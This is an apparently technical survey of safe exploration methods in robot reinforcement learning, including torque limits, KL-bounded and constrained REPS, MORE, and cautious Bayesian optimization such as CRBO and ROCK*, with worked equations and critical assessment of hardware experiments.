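The predicted lifetimes are unreliable. In Meijdam's gearbox tests, gears lasted about 40 times as long as even the better of two predictions. The predicted 4.4 minutes is close to the figure reported for the real Leo, but this match is weak evidence that torque reversals caused the real failures. The comparison between methods is more trustworthy, because the gearbox tests confirmed that limiting voltage changes makes gears last longer.

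The restriction can be temporary. In Meijdam's simulation of Leo, PADA restricted the learner's choices for the first two hours, and the learner then chose freely for another two. This increased the predicted gear life during early learning by a factor of 108 without reducing final performance. A filter that smoothed the motor voltages could match that gear life, but the robot walked less well. The filter's output depended on earlier commands, which the learner did not take into account, so the same choice in the same situation could have different effects.

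In *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, Raffin (2025) used smoother exploration to train controllers directly on a tendon-driven robot neck and a four-legged robot with springs in its joints. The method makes the disturbance depend on the robot's state, so it changes gradually as the robot moves. This made learning on the hardware possible, though Raffin found a trade-off between smoothness and performance.

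### Holding one setting for a whole trial

Leo's learner could choose a different action at every control step, whereas black-box policy search usually keeps the same parameters for a whole trial. Suppose a joint's controller sets the voltage to a gain times the distance from a target angle. The search might change the gain from 5 to 6 before a trial and keep it there until the trial ends. The voltage then changes as smoothly as the angle does, so exploration adds no jitter.

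Meijdam mentions this advantage but explains that Leo's designers did not use it because a policy with few parameters needs prior knowledge of the task and limits what the robot can learn. They wanted Leo to learn to walk without such knowledge.

Holding a setting constant protects gears only if the setting produces smooth motion. If the gain is too high, a small delay in the controller can make the joint overshoot and swing back repeatedly, reversing the torque each time. Even a setting that produces smooth motion can make a robot fall, push too hard or hit something.

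Lundell and colleagues had a simulated arm learn to reach a point near an obstacle, drawing the exploration noise once per trial. Without obstacle avoidance, the arm hit something in four of ten learning runs. Preventing such collisions requires a limit on what the policy can make the machine do.

### A torque limit that depends on the robot's record

One option is to limit the force. The rule by Held and colleagues that p · T must not exceed D, described earlier, comes from the problem

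maximize E[R] subject to E[d] ≤ D

where R is the return and d is the damage. Nobody can calculate E[d] for an untested policy, so the rule replaces it with an upper bound, the probability p of breaking a safety rule times the torque limit T. This also assumes that the robot does damage only when it breaks that rule.

The robot can measure p only for trials it has already run, but the limit has to hold for the next ones. By then the learner will have updated the policy and the torque limit may have risen, and either change could make the robot less safe. The method therefore adds an allowance for each:

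T_next = D / (p + Δ₁ + Δ₂)

Δ₁ is the probability that the policy commands more torque than the current limit permits. A higher limit would allow some of that extra torque, and the method treats all of it as unsafe. Δ₂ is the largest share of the policy's actions that the update could change. We can estimate it because the learning algorithm restricts the size of each update, and it is about 13 percentage points with the setting used on the robot.

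Suppose the robot breaks the rule 10% of the time, commands too much torque another 7% of the time, and has a damage limit of 0.5. The torque limit would be 0.5/0.10, or 5 newton-metres, without the allowances, and 0.5/0.30, or about 1.7 newton-metres, with them. In the experiments, the limit could also rise by at most 5% per update.

Held and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot that had to swirl a full cup without tilting it too far. The policy first learned in a simulator, then had to adapt to a second simulated robot with much lighter parts and far less damping. Over five runs, the method kept the estimated damage below the limit, while a fixed torque limit of 3 newton-metres led to high damage early on. Removing either allowance pushed the damage over the limit. With other values of D, even the full method sometimes exceeded the limit because it estimated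 p from only five trials per update, a problem that larger batches solved.

They also ran the method on a real PR2, where the estimated damage stayed below the limit in all three runs. In a separate test with a cup full of almonds, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in about eight minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. The almond test is useful evidence because it counts actual spills, whereas the other results are estimates calculated by multiplying a torque limit by a rate of rule-breaking.

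The starting torque should be below the damage limit D, so that the limit holds even if the robot breaks the rule all the time. But the real arm had so much friction that Held and colleagues started it at 1.8 newton-metres, with D set to 1.3. The first batch would therefore have exceeded the limit if the robot had broken the rule more than about 72% of the time.

To use this method, engineers need a safety rule that sensors can check, a tolerable level of damage, and some idea of how damage grows with torque. The method bounds damage only on average, and it works only where low torque is safe. Low torque makes an arm move gently, but it may cause a walking robot to collapse. Gears would benefit from weaker reversals, though the limit doesn't make them less frequent.

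### Ranking collision avoidance above the learned motion

Lundell and colleagues restrict the direction of motion instead. They give the robot a ranked list of tasks, with avoiding collisions and joint limits at the top and the motion it is learning at the bottom. The arm carries out the learned policy's movement only as far as the higher tasks allow.

The ranking works through the joint speeds q̇. For each task, a matrix A, built from the arm's geometry, converts joint speeds into the speed of something that matters for the task, such as the gripper's approach to a wall. A vector b sets the desired limit. At every control step, the program works down the list and solves

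minimize ‖s‖² + λ‖q̇‖²

subject to A q̇ ≤ b + s

while keeping the results already achieved for all higher tasks. The slack s measures how far the current task falls short, and the term with λ discourages very high joint speeds. The learned motion comes last, so it can use only the freedom that the other tasks leave over.

Suppose a gripper is 10 centimetres from a wall, and the avoidance task limits its approach to 10 centimetres per second. The limit shrinks in proportion to the distance. If the learner commands 50 centimetres per second towards the wall and 20 along it, the arm moves at 10 towards the wall and 20 along it. At one centimetre from the wall, it can approach at only one centimetre per second. However much noise the learner adds, the gripper slows down before it reaches the wall.

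In the simulated reaching task, adding obstacle avoidance reduced the learning runs with a collision from four in ten to none. However, the arm did not learn the task in any of those runs, even with up to 300 trials in each. Lundell and colleagues then added a task that kept the gripper on a plane containing the target. This reduced the parameters from 747 to 98, and all ten runs succeeded, after an average of 84 trials. They also used much less exploration noise in this version, so the smaller search space may not fully explain the improvement.

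They used more of this prior knowledge on a real ABB YuMi, a robot with two seven-jointed arms. Higher-ranked tasks kept the gripper facing the object and moved it along a cylinder around it, so one arm had to learn only where to grasp. It learned to grasp a box after an average of 16 trials and an irregular toy after 39, and succeeded in all ten runs with each. These tests show that the method can learn quickly on hardware, but the comparison of collisions with and without avoidance comes only from the simulator.

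The engineers have to know the arm's geometry and the position of every obstacle, and write the avoidance tasks before learning begins. The method cannot avoid an obstacle that is missing from its model, such as a person who reaches into the workspace. If two tasks at the top of the list conflict, the slack lets the program compromise between them, which may violate both. The program only calculates joint speeds, so a separate controller has to make the arm follow them accurately.

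## A tracked rover whose learning updates were limited

Engineers can also limit how far each learning update may move the search distribution. *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, 2016) describes doing this with a tracked search-and-rescue rover that has movable flippers at the front and rear to help it climb. The rover had to learn to cross a wooden pallet without toppling over or hitting the ground hard. The method extends relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Peters, Mülling and Altün introduced in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2010).

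### How REPS weights the trials

The original REPS adjusts the probability of single actions. The rover used a later, episodic version, which adjusts the probability of whole parameter settings. If q is the old search distribution and p the new one, it solves

maximize Σ p(θ) R(θ)

subject to Σ p(θ) log[ p(θ) / q(θ) ] ≤ ε and Σ p(θ) = 1

The sum with the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when p and q are the same, and it grows as p puts more probability on settings that were rare under q. Without this limit, the best p would put all its probability on the single setting with the highest return.

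The method of Lagrange multipliers turns each limit into a price, η for divergence and λ for total probability. The quantity to maximize becomes

L = Σ p(θ) ( R(θ) − η log[ p(θ) / q(θ) ] − λ ) + ηε + λ

Setting its derivative with respect to each p(θ) to zero gives

R(θ) − η log[ p(θ) / q(θ) ] − η − λ = 0

and therefore

p(θ) ∝ q(θ) · exp( R(θ) / η )

The learner knows R only at the N settings it has drawn from q and tried. It gives each trial a weight proportional to exp(Rᵢ/η), then fits a new Gaussian to the weighted trials. The engineer chooses ε, and the computer finds the matching η, called the temperature, by minimizing

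g(η) = ηε + η log[ (1/N) Σ exp(Rᵢ/η) ]

in the form that *Learning Active Task-Oriented Exploration Policies for Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2020) gives. Here is an invented example with one parameter and three trials, at two temperatures.

| | η = 5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of θ = 6 (return 3) | 42.2% | 70.5% |
| Weight of θ = 4 (return 2) | 34.6% | 25.9% |
| Weight of θ = 2 (return 0) | 23.2% | 3.5% |
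| New centre (old centre 4) | 4.38 | 5.34 |
| New standard deviation (old 1.63) | 1.57 | 1.08 |
| KL divergence of the weights | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The three trials count almost equally at the high temperature and the centre barely moves, while the best trial dominates at the low temperature. A bound of ε = 0.1 would put the temperature at about 2.5. With three trials, any ε above 1.1 imposes no limit, because the divergence is 1.1 when the best trial gets all the weight.

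The KL bound applies to the weights, but the machine uses settings drawn from the fitted Gaussian. At η = 1, the old and new Gaussians in the example differ by 0.47, although the weights differ from equal ones by only 0.38. Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2024) point out in *Robust Black-Box Optimization for Stochastic Search and Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that REPS therefore does not guarantee its bound in practice.

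### A price for unwanted trials

Pecka and colleagues gave every trial a safety value S, which is 1 if the trial was safe and 0 if it was not. They then added a limit on the probability of an unsafe trial:

Σ p(θ) ( 1 − S(θ) ) ≤ δ

This limit has its own price, γ, and the weights become

p(θ) ∝ q(θ) · exp( [ R(θ) − γ(1 − S(θ)) ] / η )

An unsafe trial thus counts as if its return were lower by γ. Suppose the best trial in the table was unsafe and δ is 0.2. At η = 1, a γ of about 2.3 cuts that trial's weight from 70.5% to 20%, and most of the weight it loses goes to the trial with return 2. If few enough trials are already unsafe, γ is zero and the method is ordinary REPS.

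The computer recalculates γ and η together at each update. With an ordinary penalty, an engineer has to decide how many metres of progress to deduct for a hard landing, and Pecka and colleagues note that the right weighting is usually unclear. With this method, the engineer only has to choose a tolerable share of unsafe trials. In a one-parameter test where the highest return lay in the unsafe region, 60.6% of draws were safe, against a required minimum of 60%.

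The two limits can conflict. If 80% of the draws from the old distribution are unsafe, reducing that share to 20% takes at least three updates with ε = 0.1, so the KL bound can also slow the search's exit from a dangerous region.

### Crossing the pallet

In each trial the rover drove forward at constant speed for 30 seconds, and the return was the distance it covered. The policy's inputs were the pitch of the rover's body and the height of the ground about 20 centimetres ahead. To get the angle of the front flippers, it multiplied each input by a gain and added a constant. It did the same for the rear flippers with separate gains and a separate constant, for a total of six parameters.

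Pecka and colleagues used a physics simulator to check which trials were safe. A trial was unsafe if the rover toppled, hit something hard, or struck an object with a delicate part such as a sensor. They required a cautious simulator, which could reject safe settings but must never accept an unsafe one. An engineer can achieve this by simulating each trial with several values of an uncertain quantity, such as the grip of the tracks, and keeping the worst result.

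The search began entirely in the simulator, with 10 to 30 updates of about 150 trials each. In two runs without the safety limit, the share of safe trials quickly dropped to almost zero, because the search found fast ways over the pallet that made the rover hit the ground too hard. One of these runs reached a higher return than any run with the limit, so the limit reduced performance somewhat.

The runs with the limit were much safer, but most of the time they still missed their target of 80% safe trials. Pecka and colleagues do not report the number of unsafe trials, but at 150 simulated trials per update, anything below 80% means more than 30 unsafe trials per update. They attribute the missed targets to the shape of the safe region, which a Gaussian fits badly. For instance, if settings near 1 and 3 are safe and those near 2 are not, a Gaussian fitted to the safe trials will be centred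 on 2. Drawing from the weighted trials without fitting a Gaussian gave better results. One run that started near a particularly safe setting stayed above 80%, but its return rose very slowly.

For the trials on the real rover, the researchers drew settings from the learned distribution, tested each in the simulator, and ran only those that passed. The first ten real trials had an average return of 0.73, compared with 0.80 in simulation, and the next ten averaged 0.85. The researchers also compared a learned policy with an earlier controller for the same task, which had needed a large set of hand-labelled data. Over ten trials with each, the learned policy produced dangerous accelerations no more often than the earlier controller.

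Pecka and colleagues describe the learning process itself as safe and credit the cautious simulator. That explanation seems right, since even if the search had met its limit on unsafe trials, one real trial in five could have gone wrong. The limit mainly reduced the number of draws needed for screening. Finding ten approved settings takes about 14 draws if 70% of draws are safe, but about 500 if only 2% are. The protection therefore depends on the simulator never passing an unsafe setting, and its friction and other physical values were estimated by hand. Twenty real trials are too few to check this. Even if none of them went wrong, the true rate of unsafe trials could plausibly be as high as 14%.

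Later methods apply both limits to neural networks with thousands of parameters. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derives an update that should raise the return while keeping expected costs, such as penalties for unsafe behaviour, within a limit throughout learning. Its tests used simulated walking robots. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) gives an upper bound on the expected probability of failure at every update, which holds with high probability. Its algorithm also measures the KL divergence after each update and shortens the step if the divergence is too large, which REPS does not do. Like the torque limit on the PR2, both methods bound only an average over many trials.

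### What the KL bound leaves open

Robotics papers often present the KL bound as a safety measure in its own right. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), for example, describes it as promoting safe exploration because new trials stay near old ones. The bound does limit how much risk each update can add. If 1% of draws from the old distribution are unsafe, an update with ε = 0.1 can raise that share to at most 8%, whatever the shape of the dangerous region. But the limit applies to each update separately, so the next two can raise the share to 23% and then 43%.

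The bound also measures distance relative to the current spread. For a Gaussian with one parameter and a fixed standard deviation σ, the centre can move by at most

Δ = σ √(2ε)

which is 0.45σ when ε = 0.1. If the initial σ is ten times too large, the permitted step is ten times too large as well. The bound then makes it harder to correct the mistake. With six parameters, as on the rover, an update with ε = 0.1 can narrow the spread in all directions by only about 13%, so it takes more than five updates to halve it. Every trial in the meantime comes from a distribution that is too wide.

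The KL divergence also contains no information about the machine. A joint may move smoothly with a gain of 9.9 and swing out of control with a gain of 10.1. A search distribution centred on 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would often produce both, and moving its centre to 9.85 would make the bad gain more likely while producing very little divergence. A limit based on a surrogate's uncertainty at least depends on where the search has already run trials, whereas the KL bound depends only on the old distribution, including the parts no trial has tested.

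### When small updates stop the search too early

Peters and colleagues warn that an excessively large ε can destroy the policy, and that the right value depends on the problem and the number of samples. A very small ε has drawbacks too. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) tested several bounds on simulated robots. On an obstacle course, a loose bound on the centre's movement lowered performance and a very tight one slowed learning. On another task, the tightest bound tested, 0.001, worked best.

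A more surprising drawback is that the search can stop before it finds a good setting. The formula REPS uses to fit the new Gaussian slightly underestimates the spread. With ten trials per update, it loses about 10% of the variance on average, even if ε is so small that all ten trials have equal weight. After seven such updates, less than half the variance is left. The centre has typically moved by about 0.7 of the original standard deviation, but in a random direction, because equal weights do not favour the better settings. A larger ε also narrows the distribution, as the table above shows, but it moves the centre towards better settings.

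Peters and colleagues saw the search settle too early in a simulated table-tennis task, where REPS learned to choose between strokes. When the starting policy succeeded about 24% of the time, the success rate quickly settled at about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59%. On a real machine, a narrow start is safer but makes the search more likely to stop at a mediocre setting.

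### A separate limit on narrowing

Abdolmaleki, Lioutikov and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Relative Entropy Stochastic Search*, traced the problem to the way a search spends its KL budget. The quickest way to raise the average return is usually to narrow the distribution around the best settings found so far, so narrowing uses up most of the permitted divergence and leaves little for moving the centre. Their method, MORE, therefore adds a second limit,

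H(p) ≥ H_min

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a Gaussian it depends only on the covariance and not on the centre. MORE resets H_min at each update so that the entropy can fall by only 1% of the way to a final minimum.

MORE also replaces the weighted trials with a surrogate, a quadratic function fitted to recent returns:

R̂(θ) = −½ θᵀAθ + θᵀa + a₀

With a quadratic surrogate and a Gaussian search distribution, the best new distribution is also a Gaussian, and the computer can calculate its KL divergence from the old one exactly. This removes the gap between the weights and the fitted Gaussian. If Λ is the inverse of the covariance, the update is

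Λ_new = ( η Λ_old + A ) / ( η + ω )

where ω is the price of the entropy limit. Take one parameter with a variance of 1, A = 1 and η = 4. Without the entropy limit, ω is zero, Λ rises to 1.25 and the variance falls to 0.8. With ω = 1, the variance stays at 1 and only the centre can move.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the entropy limit on a simulated arm with five joints and 25 parameters. When they let the entropy fall by up to 4% of the remaining distance per update, the search stopped too early. A limit of 0.001% made it take too long, and 1% worked well. On a version with 30 joints and 150 parameters, MORE reached an average return of −6,571, compared with −15,460 for CMA-ES. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that the comparison with other methods did not show whether the improvement came from the entropy limit or the quadratic surrogate. The entropy test partly answers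 this objection, because it kept the surrogate and changed only the limit.

The entropy limit keeps the search from settling on a poor policy by keeping the distribution wide, but this prolongs risky exploration if part of the distribution lies in a dangerous region. The surrogate also has a drawback, since a full quadratic function of 25 parameters has 351 coefficients to estimate.

The original MORE had a single KL bound for the centre and the covariance. Hüttenrauch and Neumann found that raising it mostly produced large changes in the covariance, which could make the search diverge. Their extension, CAS-MORE, bounds each separately. In their simulated robot tasks, they used a bound of 0.05 for the centre, which allows a step of about 0.32 standard deviations, and 0.005 for the covariance. They also added a rule, like the one in CMA-ES, that widens the distribution when the centre keeps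 moving in the same direction. They note that robot engineers often have to start with a narrow distribution because wide exploration could be dangerous, and the original MORE could never widen it.

### Lucky trials and rankings

The preprint of this work, *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control*, argues that ranking-based optimizers such as CMA-ES ignore the quality of the settings they try. They may find a good centre while many trials around it go badly. The preprint measures this by *regret*, the expected gap between the current result and the best possible one.

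Ranking trials by their returns also favours lucky ones. In one simulated task, an arm had to reach as far as possible into a narrow hole without touching the sides or the bottom. The hole's depth varied at random between 0.98 and 1.02 metres. Apart from a small penalty for effort, a setting that stops at 0.97 metres always scores 1.97, because it never touches the bottom. A setting of 1.00 metre scores 2.00 half the time and about 0.10 when it hits the bottom, an average of 1.05. But in a batch that contains both, the deep trials that miss the bottom rank first. CMA-ES takes its new centre from the better half of the batch, so it moves deeper, and the collisions have little effect. MORE fits its surrogate to the returns themselves, so a collision lowers the predicted return.

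The experiments support this. With no noise in the task, CMA-ES found a centre that reached closer to the bottom than CAS-MORE's, but its trials often hit the walls on the way. With noise and a return given only at the end of each trial, CMA-ES consistently learned policies that collided. In the preprint's table-tennis task, CAS-MORE returned nearly every ball and CMA-ES about 60%. In a harder version in the 2024 paper, where the ball had to land within 10 centimetres of the table's far edge, CAS-MORE succeeded about 90% of the time and CMA-ES again about 60%.

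The advantage depends on leaving the bad returns unclipped. Some noise-free tasks needed a version of CAS-MORE that clips extreme returns before fitting the surrogate, and this version collided slightly more often in the noisy hole-reaching task. Neither version limits the number of collisions. Both avoid collisions only to the extent that they lower the average return, so a policy with rare crashes could still have the highest average return if the reward for success were high enough. The learning runs in the 2024 hole-reaching experiment were also far too long for most hardware, at about 12 million time steps, or some 60,000 trials of 200 steps each.

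## An inverted pendulum tuned only where the surrogate was confident

A surrogate's uncertainty depends on where the machine has already run trials, unlike the KL bound on the rover's updates. A search can therefore use this uncertainty to stay near familiar settings. *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search*, by Fröhlich, Klenske and Zeilinger (2020), proposes a simple way to do this, called confidence region Bayesian optimization (CRBO). Its main test was adapting a controller trained in simulation to a real inverted pendulum.

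### Why ordinary Bayesian optimization starts at the edges

Ordinary Bayesian optimization tends to try the edges of the permitted range of gains early, as the first section explained. Engineers usually make this range wide, because a narrow one might exclude the best setting. The corners of the range, where every gain is at its minimum or maximum, often produce the most extreme controllers on hardware.

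*Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates the effect on a simple function with its optimum well inside the range. The paper links the effect to acquisition functions that consider only the next trial. A trial at an edge looks valuable because the uncertainty there is high, but it reduces uncertainty on only one side because there are no settings beyond the edge.

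Their correction applies when the engineer is confident that the optimum is not on the boundary. If the search proposes a setting within 1% of an edge, the program does not run it. Instead, it adds to the GP the assumption that results get worse towards that edge, refits the GP, and chooses again. On 100 random functions of three parameters, this found good settings at least as quickly as ordinary Bayesian optimization. It would give a machine little protection, because the program would still run a setting 2% from the edge, which can be almost as extreme.

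In *ROCK⋆*, Hwangbo, Gehring and colleagues (2014) warn that a search that starts on the boundary may harm the robot, or at least requires sophisticated safety checks.

### A limit on the surrogate's uncertainty

CRBO keeps the usual surrogate and acquisition function but restricts where the next trial can be. Let sd₀ be the GP's prior standard deviation, its uncertainty before any trial. The next θ must satisfy

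sd(θ) ≤ γ · sd₀

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. In the invented cart-pole example from the first section, the upper confidence bound sent the next trial to −10, where the standard deviation was 15. If 15 was also the prior value, γ = 0.5 would set the limit at 7.5 and rule that trial out.

We can work out how far from a single trial the rule lets the search go. Suppose the machine has run one setting θ₀ and measured its return without noise. With the squared exponential kernel, a common choice, the covariance between the returns at θ₀ and at a setting a distance r away is

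k(θ, θ₀) = sd₀² · exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the similarity fades. At a distance of ℓ the correlation between the two returns is about 0.61. The standard GP formula for the remaining variance then gives

sd(θ)² = sd₀² − k(θ, θ₀)² / sd₀² = sd₀² · [ 1 − exp(−r² / ℓ²) ]

Putting this into the rule and dividing by sd₀² leaves

1 − exp(−r² / ℓ²) ≤ γ²

and solving for r gives the largest permitted distance,

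r₀ = ℓ √( −ln(1 − γ²) )

With γ = 0.5 the radius is 0.54ℓ, and with γ = 0.9 it is 1.29ℓ. As γ approaches 1, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the radius grows without limit, so at γ = 1 only the engineer's original range restricts the search and the method is ordinary Bayesian optimization. The rule is equivalent to requiring a minimum correlation between the return at the new setting and the return already measured, which is 0.87 for γ = 0.5 and 0.44 for γ = 0.9.

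The experiments used the Matérn 5/2 kernel instead, which assumes a less smooth function. Solving the same condition numerically for this kernel gives slightly smaller radii, 0.43ℓ and 1.16ℓ. Noise shrinks the region further. With γ = 0.5, if the noise variance is more than a third of the prior variance, the GP is still too uncertain after a single trial for any setting to be allowed, even the one just tried.

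The radius limits the total distance, however many parameters there are. With 112 parameters and γ = 0.5, the search can change one parameter by 0.54ℓ or all of them by about 0.05ℓ each. By contrast, draws from a Gaussian search distribution with a fixed step size land further from its mean as the number of parameters grows.

CRBO uses the full radius immediately, placing its first few trials at random on the surface of the ball around θ₀ to find which direction improves the return. Each new trial then extends the permitted region, which can grow towards better settings and bend around poor ones. Fröhlich and colleagues refit the length scale ℓ after every trial. Because r₀ is proportional to ℓ, a fit that overestimates the function's smoothness also makes the permitted steps too long.

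### A worst case that depends on an unknown slope

If the return cannot change by more than L per unit of distance, the radius also limits how bad the next trial can be. L is the Lipschitz constant, and the bound is

J(θ_next) ≥ J(θ_near) − r₀ · L

where θ_near is the closest setting already tried. For example, if that setting has an average return of 0.8, the radius is 0.2 and L is 1, the next setting's average return is at least 0.6.

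Nobody knows L for a real machine. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest estimating it as the steepest slope of the GP's mean, and they acknowledge that too low an estimate can invalidate the bound. The estimate is most likely to be too low where the bound matters most. If every trial so far has kept the pendulum upright and the return has changed gently from one to the next, the estimated slope will be gentle too. If the next setting is past the point where the pendulum falls, the true slope might be 4 instead of 1, and the average return could drop to zero. Correcting the estimate would require data from that trial, which the bound was meant to rule out.

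The radius is also an approximation, because it is calculated from a single trial, and several trials together reduce the GP's uncertainty more than any one of them does. With a squared exponential kernel, γ = 0.5 and two noiseless trials 0.54ℓ apart, the rule permits a third trial on the same line up to 0.76ℓ beyond the second. To keep the bound valid, an engineer would have to use the actual distance to the nearest trial instead of r₀.

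The permitted region also grows around failed trials, because the GP's uncertainty is low near them too. Only the acquisition function steers the search away from them, because their predicted return is low. CRBO also predicts that settings far from any trial will match the best return so far, because it subtracts that return from all the data before fitting a GP with a prior mean of zero. By contrast, Marco and colleagues assumed that every untried controller for their cart-pole was unstable.

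### From a simulated controller to a real pendulum

The hardware was a Furuta pendulum, a freely swinging rod on the end of a horizontal arm that a motor rotates. The controller had to keep the rod upright while the arm followed a smooth back-and-forth movement. A small neural network computed the motor commands, and the search tuned only the weights of its last layer. Before the search, the network had learned in simulation to imitate a stabilizing controller from 30 seconds of demonstrations.

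A trial lasted 20 seconds or until the rod tipped over, and the return was higher the closer the arm stayed to its target angle. Fröhlich and colleagues ran the whole search ten times with CRBO, setting γ to 0.5, and ten times with CMA-ES. CRBO's final policy was much better, and so was its average return over all trials, which measures how well the pendulum behaved during learning.

They chose the initial step size for CMA-ES by trying three values in shorter tests on the pendulum. With σ = 0.1, where 1 is the full width of each parameter's range, the pendulum often became unstable and came close to damaging the equipment, so they used 0.05 in the full comparison. CMA-ES had learned faster and found a slightly better policy with the larger step, so some of CRBO's lead in final performance may be due to CMA-ES having to use the smaller one.

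Fröhlich and colleagues left out TuRBO, another form of Bayesian optimization, because it behaves unpredictably early in the search. They also did not run ordinary Bayesian optimization on the pendulum. CMA-ES has no surrogate, so the hardware results cannot separate the benefit of the uncertainty limit from that of using a surrogate. They did not count how often the rod fell, and the average return is an indirect measure of this, because a few bad falls among many good trials hardly change it.

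In one of the simulated experiments, a seven-jointed arm had to throw a basketball into a hoop. The search started from a demonstrated throw and had 112 parameters to tune. Fröhlich and colleagues tested each method with small, moderate and large amounts of exploration. CRBO's average return rose steadily at all three levels, whereas large exploration made every other method fail badly. TuRBO ended with a slightly better throw than CRBO, but it tried worse ones on the way.

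The three levels were not equivalent across methods, however. CRBO's largest γ was 0.9, which allows a first step of about 0.58 if the length scale is 0.5, the prior mean. The largest σ for CMA-ES was 0.1, which puts a typical draw about 1.06 from the centre when there are 112 parameters. CRBO's apparent robustness may come partly from a smaller range of steps.

CRBO had the best average return in all three further simulated tasks. On a pendulum and a cart-pole, its final policies were about as good as the other methods'. In the third task, where a car had to climb a hill with little energy, CRBO learned slowly because the returns were so noisy.

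### Controlled extrapolation on a hopping leg

Six years earlier, Hwangbo and colleagues had also tried to learn quickly without letting the search jump to distant settings. Their method, ROCK⋆, predicts the return at an untried setting from a weighted average of past trials. They work with costs, but in terms of returns the prediction is

R̂(θ) = ( Σ wᵢRᵢ + C ) / ( Σ wᵢ + 1 )

The weight wᵢ is 1 at trial i and falls towards zero with distance from it. C is the average return of the trials near the current best estimate, and it acts like one extra observation with the same weight everywhere. Far from all the trials, the other weights approach zero and the prediction approaches C, so a distant setting is never predicted to do better than that average.

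Suppose a trial at θ = 0 returned 1 and a trial at θ = 1 returned 3, so C is 2. If the weights fall as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance, the prediction peaks at about 1.85, a little beyond the better trial, and falls back almost to 2 by θ = 4. ROCK⋆ moves the centre of its search distribution to the peak, draws one new setting from around it, and updates everything after that single trial. CMA-ES waits for a whole batch and then averages the better settings, so its new centre always lies within the range of settings it has tried. ROCK⋆ can move beyond that range, but only a short way and in the direction of better results.

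Hwangbo and colleagues compared this with taking larger steps. In a simulated task with 400 parameters, they gave CMA-ES a step size ten times larger than before. At first it learned as quickly as ROCK⋆, but it failed to settle near the optimum. They add that such a wide distribution can initially produce many dangerous policies.

The hardware test used ScarlETH, a robot leg that hops in place. The policy's 31 parameters set the movement of the knee, the stiffness and damping of the joints, and the length of each hop cycle. The leg had to keep reaching the same height while the experimenters randomly slid wooden blocks of different thicknesses under its foot. Before learning, a 5.5-centimetre block changed the hopping height by about 5 centimetres. The learned policy reduced that change to about 1 centimetre by softening the knee during ground contact. CMA-ES also found a stable hopping policy,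 but it needed many more trials.

The paper describes this as safe learning, though it does not report falls, impacts or damage during the search. Fewer trials mean less wear, which supports part of the claim. ROCK⋆ limits each trial less strictly than CRBO does, because it draws its settings from a Gaussian around the predicted peak, and a Gaussian draw can land anywhere. A journal version, *Policy Learning with an Efficient Black-Box Optimization Algorithm* (2015), added a simulated four-legged robot with 12 powered joints.

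### Trust regions and estimated gradients

CRBO is a form of what Stenger and colleagues call *local* Bayesian optimization, which improves a starting policy instead of searching the whole parameter range. ROCK⋆ also searches locally, but it is not Bayesian optimization because its predictions don't include uncertainty. Some local methods use a *trust region*, usually a box around the best setting so far. TuRBO, the method left out of the pendulum experiment, enlarges its box after successes and shrinks it after failures. In the form that Fröhlich and colleagues tested, TuRBO first spread a small set of trials across the parameter range to train the surrogate, and the trust region could not protect the machine during those trials because it had not yet formed.

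Ahlers, Göllinger and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Local Bayesian Optimization for Tuning of Interpretable Controllers in Injection Molding*, adapted TuRBO to a machine that presses molten plastic into moulds. Poor settings can damage the machine and waste material. Their search starts from a simple controller that is easy to tune safely by hand, and combines a learned model of the process with a GP that corrects the model's errors. Within the trust region it chooses the setting with the highest value of

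μ(θ) − 1.645 · sd(θ)

once we convert their costs to returns. The minus sign reverses the upper confidence bound, so uncertainty now counts against a setting.

They tested the new method only in simulation, with 50 runs for each of three controllers. In the 20 steps of a run, its highest cost was that of the starting controller, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimization often tried much worse settings. With 30 parameters, ordinary Bayesian optimization found nothing better than the starting controller. But the new method's first steps were very small, because the penalty grows in proportion to distance close to a known setting, and even a small move is made only if the predicted improvement is clear. With only one parameter, ordinary Bayesian optimization improved faster at first.

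Another branch estimates the gradient, the direction in which the return rises fastest. *Local Policy Search with Bayesian Optimization* (Müller et al., 2021) uses a GP to model the gradient at the current policy and chooses trials that make the estimate more accurate. *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (He, von Rohr et al., 2024) extends this method to keep collecting data until the next policy is very likely to be an improvement. The data can come from a simulator or the real robot, depending on which is more useful for the effort involved. On hardware, a robot arm learned to balance a pendulum while following a set path.

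The guarantee from He and colleagues covers each change of policy, but not the trials that the robot runs to estimate the gradient, some of which will perform worse than the current policy. It also assumes that the GP priors for the robot and for the simulator's errors are correct.

Researchers are still extending these methods, for example with a local version of entropy search in 2026, but few have tested them on machines. Stenger and colleagues found only five local methods among their 110 hardware studies. Most of the studies tuned fewer than ten parameters, and the pendulum experiment by Fröhlich and colleagues tuned the most parameters of any they know of. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still lists higher-dimensional controllers and safety during tuning as research directions.

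### The starting policy and the missing safety limit

Staying close to known settings works well only if the search starts in a good place. Fröhlich and colleagues also compared CRBO with ordinary Bayesian optimization on random mathematical functions. They started both methods 0.3 units from the optimum in a range 2 units wide, which favours a local method like CRBO. With two parameters, CRBO had no significant advantage. With five, ordinary Bayesian optimization took about 100 trials to start concentrating on the region around the optimum, and CRBO got there much sooner.

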